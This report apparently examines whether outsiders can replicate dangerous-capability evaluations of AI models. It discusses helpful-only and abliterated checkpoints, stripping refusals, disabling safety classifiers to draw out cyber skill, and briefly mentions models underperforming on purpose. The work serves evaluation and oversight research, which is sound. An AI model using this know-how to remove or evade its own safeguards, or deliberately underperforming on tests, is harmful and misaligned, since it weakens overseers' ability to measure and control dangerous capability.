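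A helpful-only model seems an acceptable substitute for measuring the product's skill if the developer has compared the two on tasks that both attempt, but it is a poor one for measuring the product's behavior. For instance, if AISI had run its supply-chain test on a helpful-only Astra, a high rate of attacks might have come from the training that removed the refusals.

### System cards and the models on sale

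In a system card, a developer describes its tests of a model and the model's safeguards. Critics have long complained that the checkpoint in the card may not be the one on sale. Astra's card, for example, combines results from several versions. Apollo's results come from the near-final version. SecureBio took its scores for biological knowledge from a pre-release checkpoint and ran some of its longer tasks on a helpful-only version. OpenAI labels these versions, which helps, but a reader who remembers only "Astra's score" will lose the distinction.

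The mismatch continues after release because developers keep revising their models. OpenAI warns that the scores it gives for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. GPT-5.6 Sol can therefore have one score in its own system card and another in Astra's. Between the two cards, OpenAI also updated its ExploitBench metric and the software that runs the test, which raised scores slightly. A reader who compares the cards could mistake this increase for an improvement in the model.

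Developers have good reasons to test versions other than the product. A test must finish before release to influence the release decision, and the developer may still be changing the model or its safeguards then. Waiting for outside testers to finish with a frozen final version would delay every launch. Apollo had only three days even with the near-final version, and it considered the low rates of misbehaviour it found weak evidence, partly because the time was so short. Refusals can also hide what a model is able to do. OpenAI reports helpful-only results for advanced biological skills because it has trained its models to refuse much of that work, and it turned off the production classifiers for SecureBio's capability tests to draw out as much skill as possible.

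The tested version may differ from the one on sale, so test results can overstate or understate the product's risk. A pre-release version without safeguards will usually do more harmful work than an ordinary customer could get from the product. But if the developer keeps training the model after the test, the released model may be more capable than the published results show, and someone who gets past the safeguards could use that extra capability.

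## What stops an outsider from replicating the result

To repeat a capability test, an outsider needs the same checkpoint, prompts, tools, tasks and grader. Some of these are on public websites and cost a few hundred dollars to use, but others exist only on a developer's servers.

### Finding and obtaining the checkpoint

An outsider must first work out which weights the tester used. For open-weight models this can be easy, because Hugging Face, the main site that hosts them, gives each uploaded version its own identifier. Young recorded these identifiers when comparing abliteration tools, so a reader can download the same starting weights. For a closed model, the outsider may have only a product name. The date of the test is then the best clue to the weights, but many researchers leave it out. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited papers that test language models in fields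 such as medicine, law and coding. Only 18.4% of the papers they had in full gave the evaluation date.

Anyone can download the stock weights of an open model, and AISI notes that providers can't change or deprecate them. Closed models, however, can become unavailable. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 worldwide after the US government decided to block foreign access to it, according to South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*. Customers could not repeat any published test of the model during the suspension.

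Modified checkpoints are harder to get, since a tester may keep the weights private to avoid giving attackers a ready-made tool. An outsider can rebuild the checkpoint, but then has to check how closely the copy matches the original. Some of the numbers needed for that check are public for Anthropic's altered GLM-5.3. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* reports that, after abliteration, the model refused about 3% of requests on JailbreakBench, 2% on HarmBench and 12% on StrongREJECT, which are three public sets of harmful requests. An outsider can run a rebuilt copy on the same sets and compare the refusal rates.

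An outsider's rebuild could match the refusal rate of Anthropic's altered copy and still differ from it in skill. In Young's experiments, the effect on mathematics depended heavily on the tool used to alter the model. ITmedia reports that Anthropic's altered copy lost only a few percent on some of the cyber evaluations. That loss would be a better target than the refusal rate, but the outsider would have to know which evaluations Anthropic used and what the original and altered versions scored.

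Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through an interface, but customers don't fully control the result, so an outsider may not be able to rebuild a version with fewer refusals this way. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on harmless questions and answers. It then fulfilled fewer unsafe requests, although the same data had made two open models fulfil more. The researchers found a mention of a check against usage policies in OpenAI's logs, and they suspected further safety measures that they could not see.

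OpenAI also flagged the team's account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of ten of the 440 questions in the safety benchmark. The researchers dropped those ten. Someone who tests a model's hacking skills through an ordinary account could lose a much larger part of their benchmark.

### Running the model the same way

Having the right model is not enough to replicate a result, as Japan's AI Safety Institute found when it ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3. The model averaged 0.61 points out of 16, according to 日本時事新聞, while its predecessor GLM-5.2 had averaged 2.80. The institute examined the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had never called the grading tool on 32 of the 41 bugs, so any exploits it had written for them would have earned no points.

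GLM-5.3 reasons in writing before it acts, but only 6.4% of the logged exchanges contained any of that reasoning. The institute changed three settings in the software that passes messages between the model and its tools, so that the software sent earlier reasoning back to the model, kept new reasoning in the context, and explicitly requested the reasoning mode. GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34, nearly fourteen times the first score, and GLM-5.2's rose to 3.37. Because the institute changed all three settings together, it could not tell how much each one mattered.

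Few researchers report even the simplest of these settings. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21.2% of full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off.

Numerical precision can also affect the result. Large models need a lot of memory, so people often store each weight with fewer bits, which slightly alters the outputs. Fraser and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that models stored at 2 bits per weight are more vulnerable to harmful requests than the same models at 4 or 8 bits. An outsider who rents access from a hosting company may not know which precision it uses. The company's prompt template, the fixed text that marks where a user's message ends and the reply begins, may also differ from the tester's. Even when all of this matches, the same weights can produce different outputs from one run to the next.

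If a test has a time limit, the result depends partly on how fast the model runs. Baptista and Chen report a timed test in which, according to Z.ai, GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack-development tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Claude Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. An outsider who ran the same weights on slower hardware would probably get fewer completed tasks in two hours.

Elicitation is easier to match when the tester publishes the settings, as Z.ai did for its own benchmark scores. noze lists them as Claude Code version 2.1.207, maximum reasoning effort, no web tools and a temperature of 1.0, which controls how randomly the model picks its next token. For CyberGym, Z.ai also deleted the Git record of past changes to each program, which might reveal how its developers fixed a bug. An outsider who skipped that step could get a higher score from the same weights. Repeating the setup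 exactly also requires an old version of Claude Code.

### Tasks, graders and money

Anthropic's Binary Exploitation tasks are internal, so an outsider cannot re-run them exactly and can only write similar ones and see whether the result is similar. Developers have good reason to keep tasks private, because a model is less likely to have memorised answers that never appeared online.

Graders can differ even when the tasks are public. ExploitBench runs the submitted code and observes what it does, so little depends on judgement. Many safety benchmarks instead use a second language model as a judge, and Fraser and colleagues cite work showing that different judges can grade the same text differently. Testers sometimes change the official grader too. Z.ai writes in its model card for GLM-5.3 that it removed PostTrainBench's original checks for use of outside services because they raised false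 alarms. An outsider who kept those checks would presumably fail some runs that Z.ai passed.

The corrected Japanese run of GLM-5.3 cost an estimated $679 and took about 74 hours, with one attempt at each of the 41 bugs. Ten attempts at each would match Anthropic's total of 410, cost about $6,800, and take about 31 days if run one after another. An altered copy probably costs more to test, since an outsider can't buy access to it from Z.ai and has to find hardware to run it. Tom's Hardware expects running it to take an enormous amount of computing power.

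These obstacles do not all rule out the same kinds of check:

| Obstacle | Exact re-run | Rebuild | Independent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tester does not identify the checkpoint | Impossible | Impossible without knowing the starting weights | Possible |
| The tester keeps an altered open-weight copy private | Needs the tester's help | Possible with a detailed description | Possible |
| The checkpoint is a closed, helpful-only model | Needs the developer's help | Impossible | Needs the developer's help, except on the public product |
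| The developer withdraws a closed model | Needs the developer's help | Impossible | Possible only on other versions |
| The tester omits serving or elicitation settings | Impossible | Possible, but a different score is hard to interpret | Possible |
| The tasks or grader are private | Needs the tester's help | Possible, but the outsider can't compare scores on those tasks | Possible with other tasks or another grader |
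| The terms of service forbid some tasks | Partial at best | Unlikely through a fine-tuning interface | Possible on the permitted tasks |
| The test is expensive | Possible with fewer attempts and a wider margin of error | The same, plus the cost of altering the model | Possible with a cheaper test |

### Whether these evaluations are really impossible to replicate

Outsiders can often replicate such evaluations when the weights are open and the method is published. After the Japanese institute corrected its settings, its average score was 8.34, close to Z.ai's own figure of about 8.70. CAISI's best-of-three score was higher, at about 9.8.

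The Japanese result also fits Anthropic's. GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution, which earns the full 16 points, on 7 of the 41 bugs. At Anthropic's rate of 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts, the expected number is 5. If every bug were equally hard, a model with that rate would succeed on 7 or more about 23% of the time. The testers used different settings and scoring rules, so none of this is an exact re-run, but the agreement makes a gross error in any of these figures unlikely.

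Outsiders cannot exactly re-run the test on Anthropic's altered copy without Anthropic's help, although many research groups can afford to rebuild the copy. For closed helpful-only models, outsiders cannot replicate the result at all unless the developer cooperates, because they have no weights to alter and no way to switch off the safeguards. Anthropic offers Mythos to vetted organisations, according to Baptista and Chen, so a few outsiders can run some tests, but only on Anthropic's terms. When a study compares an open model with a closed one, outsiders can therefore usually replicate only the open model's half.

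### Two copies built from the same recipe

An outsider who rebuilds a checkpoint assumes that the same recipe produces roughly the same model. Fraser and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council tested how far this holds for safety scores. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on Dolly and Alpaca, two sets of ordinary questions and answers, after removing any safety-related questions.

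For each combination, they trained five copies that differed only in the random seed, which fixes chance details of training such as the order of the examples. They saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. A follow-up experiment brought the total to 150 checkpoints. They gave each checkpoint 440 unsafe requests and used a judge model to classify whether it had fulfilled them.

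In every combination, fine-tuning substantially raised the share of unsafe requests that the model fulfilled, but the size of the increase was less consistent. In the most extreme case, after four passes through Dolly with an identical recipe, one copy of the Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests and another fulfilled 82%, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440.

At a sampling temperature of 0, a model always picks the most probable next token, while at 0.7 it sometimes picks others. The higher setting raised the average share of requests that the Llama copies fulfilled but had no clear effect on the Mistral copies. At 0.7, repeated tests of the same checkpoint gave different scores, and scores generally varied more for fine-tuned checkpoints than for the originals.

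In the follow-up, the researchers kept the questions but replaced the answers with ones the Llama model had written itself. Training on these answers damaged safety much less. A laboratory that publishes its training settings but not its data therefore omits something that strongly affects the result.

Two laboratories that rebuild the same modified model by fine-tuning should expect their copies to have different refusal rates, which alone can change a capability score. If one copy attempts 73% of the tasks and the other 82%, and each solves half of those it attempts, they score 36.5% and 41%. With one copy per laboratory, nobody could tell whether the gap came from a difference in method or from the random seed. Testing several copies from each would make the cause much easier to identify.

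Fraser and colleagues did not measure capability, so their results do not show whether it varies as much as compliance. They also trained on harmless data rather than deliberately removing refusals. If a team removes refusals until only 2 or 3% remain, compliance can vary much less. Much larger models may also behave differently, and abliteration involves no fine-tuning run, although tools that search for settings add their own randomness. The nine-point spread is a reason not to rely on a single copy, but it would be a mistake to use it as the margin of error for a cyber evaluation.

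### Showing that a capability exists or is missing

Some claims don't need replication. If a model writes an exploit, anyone with the vulnerable software can test whether it works. The browser exploit from Anthropic's session with GLM-5.3, which Kumari also describes, is an example. If it works and the model wrote it, then the model could do this at least once with a researcher's help, whether or not any copy of the checkpoint still exists.

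The exploit alone does not prove that the model wrote it, so a sceptic would also want the transcript or a trustworthy witness. The exploit may also show less skill than it seems to. The Japanese institute warns that GLM-5.3's training data may have included fixes and exploits for ExploitBench's known bugs. The grader checks what the submitted code did, but not which weakness it used. The benchmark also runs V8 outside the browser, so an exploit that succeeds there would still have to escape the browser's sandbox to take over a real computer.

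It is much harder to show that a model lacks a capability. GLM-5.2 had no successes on 100 of Anthropic's Binary Exploitation tasks. If a model succeeds on each task with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of failing all n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For zero successes in 100 tasks, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is about 3%. GLM-5.3 scored 4% on the same test, so zero successes do not show that GLM-5.2 is far behind.

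The 3% limit accounts only for chance under one procedure. A better procedure could raise the rate by any amount, and the Japanese institute found one for GLM-5.3. The model scored far below Claude Opus 4.8's average of 5.22 points in the first run and well above it in the corrected run. The institute had reported on 2 October, after testing GLM-5.2, that advanced exploit-writing ability had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. The first GLM-5.3 score would have seemed to confirm this. In its later report, the institute cautions that failing to find a capability under one set of conditions doesn't mean an open-weight model lacks it, because users can change the tools, information and method.

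Several small shortcomings in a test can add up to a large underestimate of a model's capability. Gringras and Salahshoor give an example with nine aspects of a test, such as the model tier, the reasoning mode and the tools. If a small shortcoming in each one reduces performance to 95%, the measured performance is 0.95⁹, or 63%, of what the model can do. At 90% each, it is 39%. They acknowledge that the aspects are not independent, so the figures are only illustrative. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts in their audit nonetheless draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models the researchers tested.

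An estimate of how many months one model trails another depends on how both were tested. If the tester draws out the closed model's best performance but not the open model's, the lag will look too long. The estimate also depends on the choice of tests. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI put GLM-5.2 about four months behind on short cyber tasks, while open models were around seven months behind on simulated networks. AISI considers the seven-month figure weaker evidence because it comes from fewer scenarios. It also says the tests may slightly underestimate open models because it did not tune those models for the evaluations.

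Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.3 vary even more with the test. On CyberGym it scored 0.7 percentage points higher than Mythos 5, but that is only about 11 of 1,507 tasks and could easily be chance, so the two models seem level. On ExploitBench it scored almost 24 points lower, which seems clearly behind. To check a lag of four months, an outsider would have to use the same tests as well as repeat the runs.

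### When agreement can replace repetition

One reply to these difficulties is that agreement between different tests matters more than exact repetition, because a re-run repeats the original test's flaws. If a model has memorised the answers, a second run of the same benchmark will give the same inflated score, while a benchmark with unfamiliar tasks might reveal this.

This argument depends on the tests having different flaws. Suppose each of two tests has a 20% chance of making a weak model look strong. If they go wrong for unrelated reasons, both will make it look strong only 4% of the time. If they always go wrong for the same reason, this will happen 20% of the time, and the second test adds nothing.

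Z.ai, CAISI, Anthropic and the Japanese institute each found substantial exploit-writing skill in GLM-5.3 using ExploitBench. Their agreement makes a mistake in any one setup less worrying, but all four used the same 41 bugs. Irregular's scenarios provide more independent support because they test multi-stage attacks on simulated networks. However, Help Net Security reports that the model often drew on memorised code in separate tests by Irregular, a flaw that any two benchmarks built from public code could share.

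Private tasks can reduce the risk that a model scores well because it memorised benchmark answers. In dualuse's *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, an older model, GLM 5.1, outperformed Claude Opus 4.6 on many public benchmarks and on an internal test. In the internal test, a model has to find and exploit vulnerabilities that dualuse had discovered itself, including one at a major American bank. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole lead. But outsiders can't inspect the tasks, so they have to trust that the test was fair.

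Agreement between different tests is good evidence for a broad claim, such as that GLM-5.3 has serious offensive skill, but it cannot confirm a particular number. Other tests might show that abliterated copies of GLM-5.3 rarely refuse, but they could not confirm that Anthropic's copy refused 2% of HarmBench requests. Agreement is also not enough when a decision depends on whether a score is 4% or zero, or whether a lag is four months or seven.

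Repeating an earlier evaluation also exposes mistakes better than running a new one. The Japanese institute got an average of 0.61 for GLM-5.3, but Z.ai had reported about 8.70 on the same benchmark, so a fault in the setup was a much more likely explanation than a weak model. If the institute had used a new benchmark of its own, it might have taken the low score as evidence that GLM-5.3 was bad at those tasks.

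Testers are more likely to look for faults when a result surprises them, so an error that produces the expected score can go unnoticed. A tester who keeps adjusting a setup until the score matches a published figure has done little to confirm that figure. The Japanese institute had a better reason for its changes, since the logs showed that the model had submitted nothing for grading on most of the bugs.

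## What an evaluation report would have to disclose

Some obstacles to replication exist only because testers left out details that they could publish without releasing any weights. Five proposals since March 2025 set out what testers should publish. None is designed mainly for checkpoints with refusals removed, but together they cover most of what a reader needs to know about a test of such a checkpoint.

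### Which version, with which safeguards

Bowen and colleagues proposed in March 2025 that AI companies report results both before and after safety mitigations such as refusal training and filters. The "before" result estimates what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards, and the "after" result shows how much the safeguards block. Either result can mislead on its own, because a model that refuses every dangerous request may still have a dangerous skill, and one that always complies may be too weak to do harm. A developer might reasonably offer a skilled model with strong refusals through an interface, but releasing its weights would be unsafe because anyone could remove the refusals.

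Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports and found that few gave results both with and without safety mitigations. OpenAI did so for its o1 model. Google tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with mitigations in place, and Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude without saying how often it refused. Bowen and colleagues want companies to give both sets of results to approved government bodies and to tell the public at least whether a model crossed a danger threshold. That public minimum is weak because it would not include the model's score, the checkpoint tested or the number of attempts.

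Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues applied the idea to four closed models in a later summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025). They had no access to versions without mitigations, so they estimated dangerous knowledge from chemistry questions mild enough for the models to answer. GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70–75% on these questions, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. The comparison shows why both numbers matter, although the chemistry score is only a proxy for dangerous capability before mitigation.

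*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) sets a more detailed standard, with a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. Developers have to state which version they tested, whether it is identical to the deployed one, which safeguards were active, and whether they used a model modified to reduce safeguards. If they tested only a version that differs from the deployed one, full marks also require an estimate of the difference in capability. Other criteria cover prompts, tools, token limits, the number of runs and statistical uncertainty. If refusals affected the test, developers should also disclose how much, for instance by giving the number of refused questions.

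The estimate of the capability difference matters because a model without mitigations is not always stronger. McCaslin and colleagues point out that o1 scored higher with mitigations than without them on two chemical and biological tests, which suggests that helpful-only training can reduce capability. Someone who saw only the scores without mitigations would have underestimated o1 on both tests.

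STREAM grades the reporting rather than the test, so a developer can get full marks for a badly designed test by describing it well. Developers may leave out hazardous details if they give them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and include a statement from that party in the report.

McCaslin and colleagues think STREAM would be relatively straightforward to extend to cyber tests, but nobody seems to have published a cyber version. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, covers threat models and danger thresholds. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model's cyber risk is acceptable, by linking each risk to test tasks, settings and results.

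A cyber standard could improve how reports identify the models tested. In a joint exercise by national AI institutes, testers from the UK, the EU and Australia ran two open-source models on two sets of hacking tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) gives the temperature, the 10 samples per task and the limit of 2.5 million tokens, but identifies the models only as "Model E" and "Model F". Anyone could download the weights and repeat the test if they knew which models these were.

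### Settings that papers leave out

Academic papers often omit even the basic settings. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.18%) disclosed every setting that applied to the model they tested. The share has risen very slowly, from 0.60% for papers published in 2023 to 3.00% for those from early 2026.

Their audit also shows why the test date matters. They used a capability index from Epoch AI to estimate how far each model was behind the best one available when it was tested. Most papers gave no test date, so the auditors assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, which put the median gap at 10.45 points. Assuming no delay raised it to 14.84, and assuming a year lowered it to 3.83, an almost fourfold difference for nearly the same papers and models.

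Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for papers that test a named language model. Its three core items are the exact model version, whether reasoning was on, and the level of capability the paper's claims are about. They estimate that reporting these three items would take about two sentences, and they want journals to reject papers that omit this information without sending them for peer review.

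VERSIO-AI is intended for tests of off-the-shelf models, and the audit excluded papers that tested only in-house or unreleased models. A report on a modified model would have to give the original model's exact name and also explain what was changed.

A newer project, *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), collects published results automatically and flags missing information, to avoid giving testers another form to fill in. Its platform covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed for reproduction. Where both a developer and an outside tester had reported a result, the outside testers had disclosed 16.6% of these settings and the developers 0.0%.

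For 98.2% of model-benchmark combinations, only one party had published a result. Where several organisations had published results for the same combination, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different settings probably explain much of this disagreement.

The cards trace each score to a benchmark, a subset and a scoring rule. This would help with GLM-5.3, whose three ExploitBench scores came from three different rules. However, the main settings Reuel and colleagues check for reproducibility are sampling, output length, the prompt template and reasoning, none of which shows whether someone altered the weights. The platform also merges different names for the same model, so two checkpoints published under one name, like those of Claude Mythos Preview, would presumably appear as one. Every field is optional, so the cards can show that information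 is missing but don't require anyone to provide it.

### Claims that rest on withheld evidence

The fifth proposal deals with evidence that a tester has good reason to keep secret. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) calls for a leading machine-learning conference to require authors to list each safety claim in a paper, along with the evidence needed to judge it. The requirement would cover any paper that reports a test of autonomous hacking, whatever the result. Authors would also have to say what kind of checkpoint they tested, and one of the listed options is a "refusal-relaxed checkpoint".

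The permitted strength of a claim would depend on who can examine the evidence. By default, authors would publish their prompts, code, scoring rules and checkpoint identifiers. If publication would be dangerous, a panel would examine the material confidentially and publish a statement on whether it supports the claim. If even a panel can't see the material, the claim could appear only as context and could not support a conclusion such as "below the danger threshold".

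Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate this with an invented paper on weapons-related questions, which runs 2,400 prompts on a model with relaxed refusals. The public gets a summary, while the panel gets the prompts, the score for each one and access to the checkpoint. The panel accepts the claim but reports two limitations that readers of a summary alone could easily have missed: the automated judge disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a sample of 200 prompts, and the model had no agent software, so the result does not apply to agents.

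They describe the April 2026 release of Claude Mythos Preview as the most cooperative disclosure currently observable. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and both AISI and a centre at the Alan Turing Institute published their own evaluations. But key sections of the risk assessment were redacted, the capability tests relied heavily on internal methods, and outsiders could not reproduce the safety-relevant claims.

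This is right about exact re-runs, but AISI ran its own attack simulations on two checkpoints, which is a fairly strong independent test of whether the model has serious offensive skill. The redactions probably matter more for judging whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

A conference can only set rules for papers submitted to it, and Anthropic, OpenAI, AISI and CAISI mostly publish their cyber results on their own websites. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies value the legitimacy of peer review. That is true of some research, but a company about to release a model is unlikely to wait for a review cycle. The panel would also start with at most five papers per cycle.

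### A minimum record

A tester could combine these proposals into a ten-item record for a modified or non-public checkpoint. The table shows such a record for Heron-2, an imaginary open-weight model. In this example, a laboratory removed the model's refusals and ran the original and modified checkpoints on 60 hacking tasks, five times each.

| Item | Where it comes from | Entry for Heron-2 |
|---|---|---|
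| Identity and date | McCaslin and colleagues; Gringras and Salahshoor; Vishwarupe and colleagues | Official weights of 3 March 2026; altered copy A; tests on 10–14 April 2026 |
| Relation to the released model | McCaslin and colleagues; Vishwarupe and colleagues | Altered copy of the public weights, without the cyber filter on the developer's own interface |
| Type of modification | McCaslin and colleagues for the fact of a modification; the detail is inferred | Abliteration with one direction; no fine-tuning; only one copy made |
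| Remaining refusals | Inferred from Bowen and colleagues' criticism of the undefined term "low-refusal" | HarmBench 4% (stock 93%); StrongREJECT 13% (stock 96%) |
| Harmless benchmarks before and after | Inferred; McCaslin and colleagues require only an estimate of the capability difference | Knowledge questions 84% and 84%; debugging practice programs 60% and 54% |
| Attempt rate separate from success | Inferred; McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving the number of refused questions | Stock: 180 of 300 runs attempted, 72 solved. Altered: 288 attempted, 99 solved |
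| Elicitation and budget | McCaslin and colleagues; partly Gringras and Salahshoor | Reasoning on; command line and Python; no internet; 2 million tokens per run, a limit that ended 60 of the altered copy's runs |
| Number of runs | McCaslin and colleagues; successes per task are inferred | Five per task, with successes listed for each task; altered copy solved 30 tasks at least once |
| Uncertainty | McCaslin and colleagues; Vishwarupe and colleagues | Altered copy: 33%, with a 95% interval of ±9.6 points |
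| What is withheld and why | McCaslin and colleagues; Vishwarupe and colleagues | Altered weights, to prevent misuse; eight tasks with unpatched bugs. A government institute has both and confirms the scores |

### The misreadings it prevents

Without this record, the laboratory might publish only that Heron-2 scored 24% before refusal removal and 33% afterwards. Readers could wrongly conclude that the alteration made the model better at hacking. The results for each task would show that the stock checkpoint attempted 36 of the tasks on every run and refused the other 24 on every run. On the 36 shared tasks, the stock checkpoint succeeded in 72 of 180 runs and the altered copy in 66. The altered copy's other 33 successes came from tasks the stock checkpoint had refused. The new attempts therefore added 11 percentage points to the score, and the lower success rate on the shared tasks subtracted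 2.

The model's ability could be higher than the altered copy's 33% score suggests. The altered copy refused only 12 of its 300 runs, so if it had attempted and solved all 12, its score would have been 37%. The same calculation for the stock checkpoint gives a range of 24% to 64%, so its score is a poor measure of skill. The token limit creates more uncertainty about the altered copy than refusals do. If all 60 runs that hit the limit had succeeded with a larger budget, the score would have been 53%.

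Scores on the harmless benchmarks suggest that the alteration did some damage, which would not have shown up on the knowledge questions alone. The debugging score fell by a tenth. If hacking skill fell by the same proportion, an undamaged copy would have scored about 37% on hacking.

Readers who know the type of modification can rule out fine-tuning as the cause of the higher score. But the laboratory made only one copy, so a peculiarity of that copy might partly explain the result.

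If the report gives refusal rates, someone who rebuilds the checkpoint can avoid mistaking a poor match for an error by the laboratory. If the developer revises Heron-2 in June and another laboratory then gets a different score, the checkpoint's identity and date show readers that the two laboratories tested different weights. Readers still have to trust that the record names the right checkpoint. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the integrity of current evaluation reports likewise rests on the developer's word. A cryptographic identifier could help. Stating how the checkpoint relates to the released model keeps readers from assuming that customers could get the same results through the developer's filtered interface.

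To compare models, readers need to know the number of runs and how successes were counted. The modified checkpoint succeeded in 33% of runs but solved 50% of the tasks at least once. If a rival model's score were based on its best of five attempts, comparing that score with the 33% would make the rival look much stronger than it is.

The interval depends on what the tester counts as one observation. Here the success rates on the 60 tasks have a standard deviation of 0.38, so

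1.96 × 0.38 / √60 ≈ 0.096

or 9.6 points. Treating all 300 runs as independent would give only 5.3 points. A rival's score of 40% would lie outside the narrow interval but inside the wider one, so the narrow interval could make a difference due to the choice of tasks look like a difference in skill.

The last entry shows how much has been checked. An institute has confirmed the scores, but nobody else has seen the eight private tasks, so a flaw in those tasks would be harder to find.

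A developer could use the same record for a closed, helpful-only model. It would compare that model with the product instead of a stock checkpoint, running the same harmless benchmarks on both. Outsiders could not download the starting weights, so they would depend much more on the entry describing how the tested version relates to the product. Some developers already have to write reports on models they use only internally. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* is a guide to these reports, which cover safeguards and remaining risks under three regulatory frameworks. Developers could include the ten entries in the same reports.

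Almost everything in the record is a number or a short description that would be of little use to an attacker, so safety is a poor excuse for leaving out the number of runs or the attempt rate. The main drawback is extra work, because the tester also has to run the stock checkpoint.

### How much to release

The record helps readers interpret a score, but they still have to trust the tester unless someone can repeat the test. For that, a checker needs the altered weights, or a method detailed enough to rebuild them, and an attacker could use the same things. The tester has roughly three choices:

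| Choice | Checks it allows | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the altered weights, full method and tasks | Anyone with enough hardware can re-run the test | A working copy that the tester can never recall |
| Give them only to vetted parties | A few organisations can re-run the test, and others must trust them | Nothing unless the material leaks |
| Publish only a summary with the minimum record | Independent tests, and an approximate rebuild if the starting weights are public | Mainly the knowledge that the modification works |

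Modified copies of GLM-5.3 are already online and a new one is cheap to make, so withholding Anthropic's copy protects only against attackers who would use it and could not find or make one as good. If 100 attackers would use Anthropic's copy and 90 of them could get an equally good one elsewhere, withholding it would stop at most ten.

A laboratory still has reasons to withhold its modified checkpoint. The public copies may refuse more often or have lost more skill, and an attacker who downloads one has to test whether it works. A checkpoint from a well-known laboratory, published with its test results, would spare the attacker that testing.

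A laboratory could avoid adding to the supply of modified copies by testing one that is already public. Anyone with the same copy could repeat the test exactly. But the laboratory would know less about how the copy's maker had altered it. Naming the copy could also direct attackers to the best one available, a risk the laboratory could reduce by naming it only to vetted checkers.

The case for withholding the method is weaker when a tester has only removed refusals. Abliteration is already public, so stating that a laboratory removed one direction reveals almost nothing new, though the exact settings might save an attacker some searching. Disclosing training that adds skill carries more risk. For example, OpenAI could have helped attackers if it had published the recipe and data for its hacking training of gpt-oss. A tester who has done both could publish the details of the refusal removal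 and keep the hacking training confidential.

Secrecy is most protective when a helpful-only model is closed, because no similar version is public. Releasing the weights would give everyone the developer's product without its refusals, so the most outsiders can reasonably ask for is vetted access. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), several developers already share many details of their evaluations with selected outside organisations, such as national AI safety institutes.

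That protection probably weakens with time. AISI puts open-weight models only months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, so a year-old helpful-only checkpoint may offer an attacker little more than a current open-weight model with its refusals removed. The developer would still have commercial reasons to keep the weights private, but the safety reasons for withholding old transcripts and tasks would be much weaker, provided the software makers had fixed any bugs they reveal.

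In a confidential review, reviewers may leak material or be too close to the company. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose access logs, fixed terms and a rule that reviewers step aside if they have written a paper with the submitting authors in the past five years. They compare the review panel to medical ethics boards and to the teams that examine software flaws before anyone publishes them. These precedents make confidential review plausible, but few people can judge an advanced cyber test, and many of them have probably worked with the companies concerned.

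If a tester publishes only a summary, Vishwarupe and colleagues would limit what the tester may conclude. This works well for a claim that a model is safe, because a developer that cannot show its evidence should not get the benefit of the doubt, but it works less well for a warning. Defenders lose time to prepare if readers discount a true warning because the evidence is secret, while governments may restrict a harmless model if readers accept a false one, perhaps benefiting the competitor that issued it.

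The stock weights of GLM-5.3 were public, and Irregular and Japan's AI Safety Institute published their own tests within about a month, so readers no longer had to rely on Anthropic's word alone. Outsiders cannot run such tests on a closed model unless the developer gives them access.

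## Giving outside testers access to the checkpoint

A developer that wants outsiders to check a closed model can give them anything from an ordinary customer account to the model's weights. The kind of access determines what they can check.

| Access | What a tester can check | What the tester still cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What an ordinary customer can get from the product | Skill hidden by refusals and filters, and anything before release |
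| Interface with safeguards off | Skill that the classifiers would block | Skill on tasks that the weights themselves refuse |
| Helpful-only model | Skill on most tasks that the product would refuse | Whether the product has exactly the same skill |
| Permission to fine-tune | Whether more training reveals or adds skill | What happens inside the model |
| Weights in a controlled environment | The effect of abliteration, and internal signs that a model is underperforming on purpose | How the developer ran its own test |
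| Internal records | Whether a published score matches the logs, and what the developer left out | Whether a new run would give the same score |

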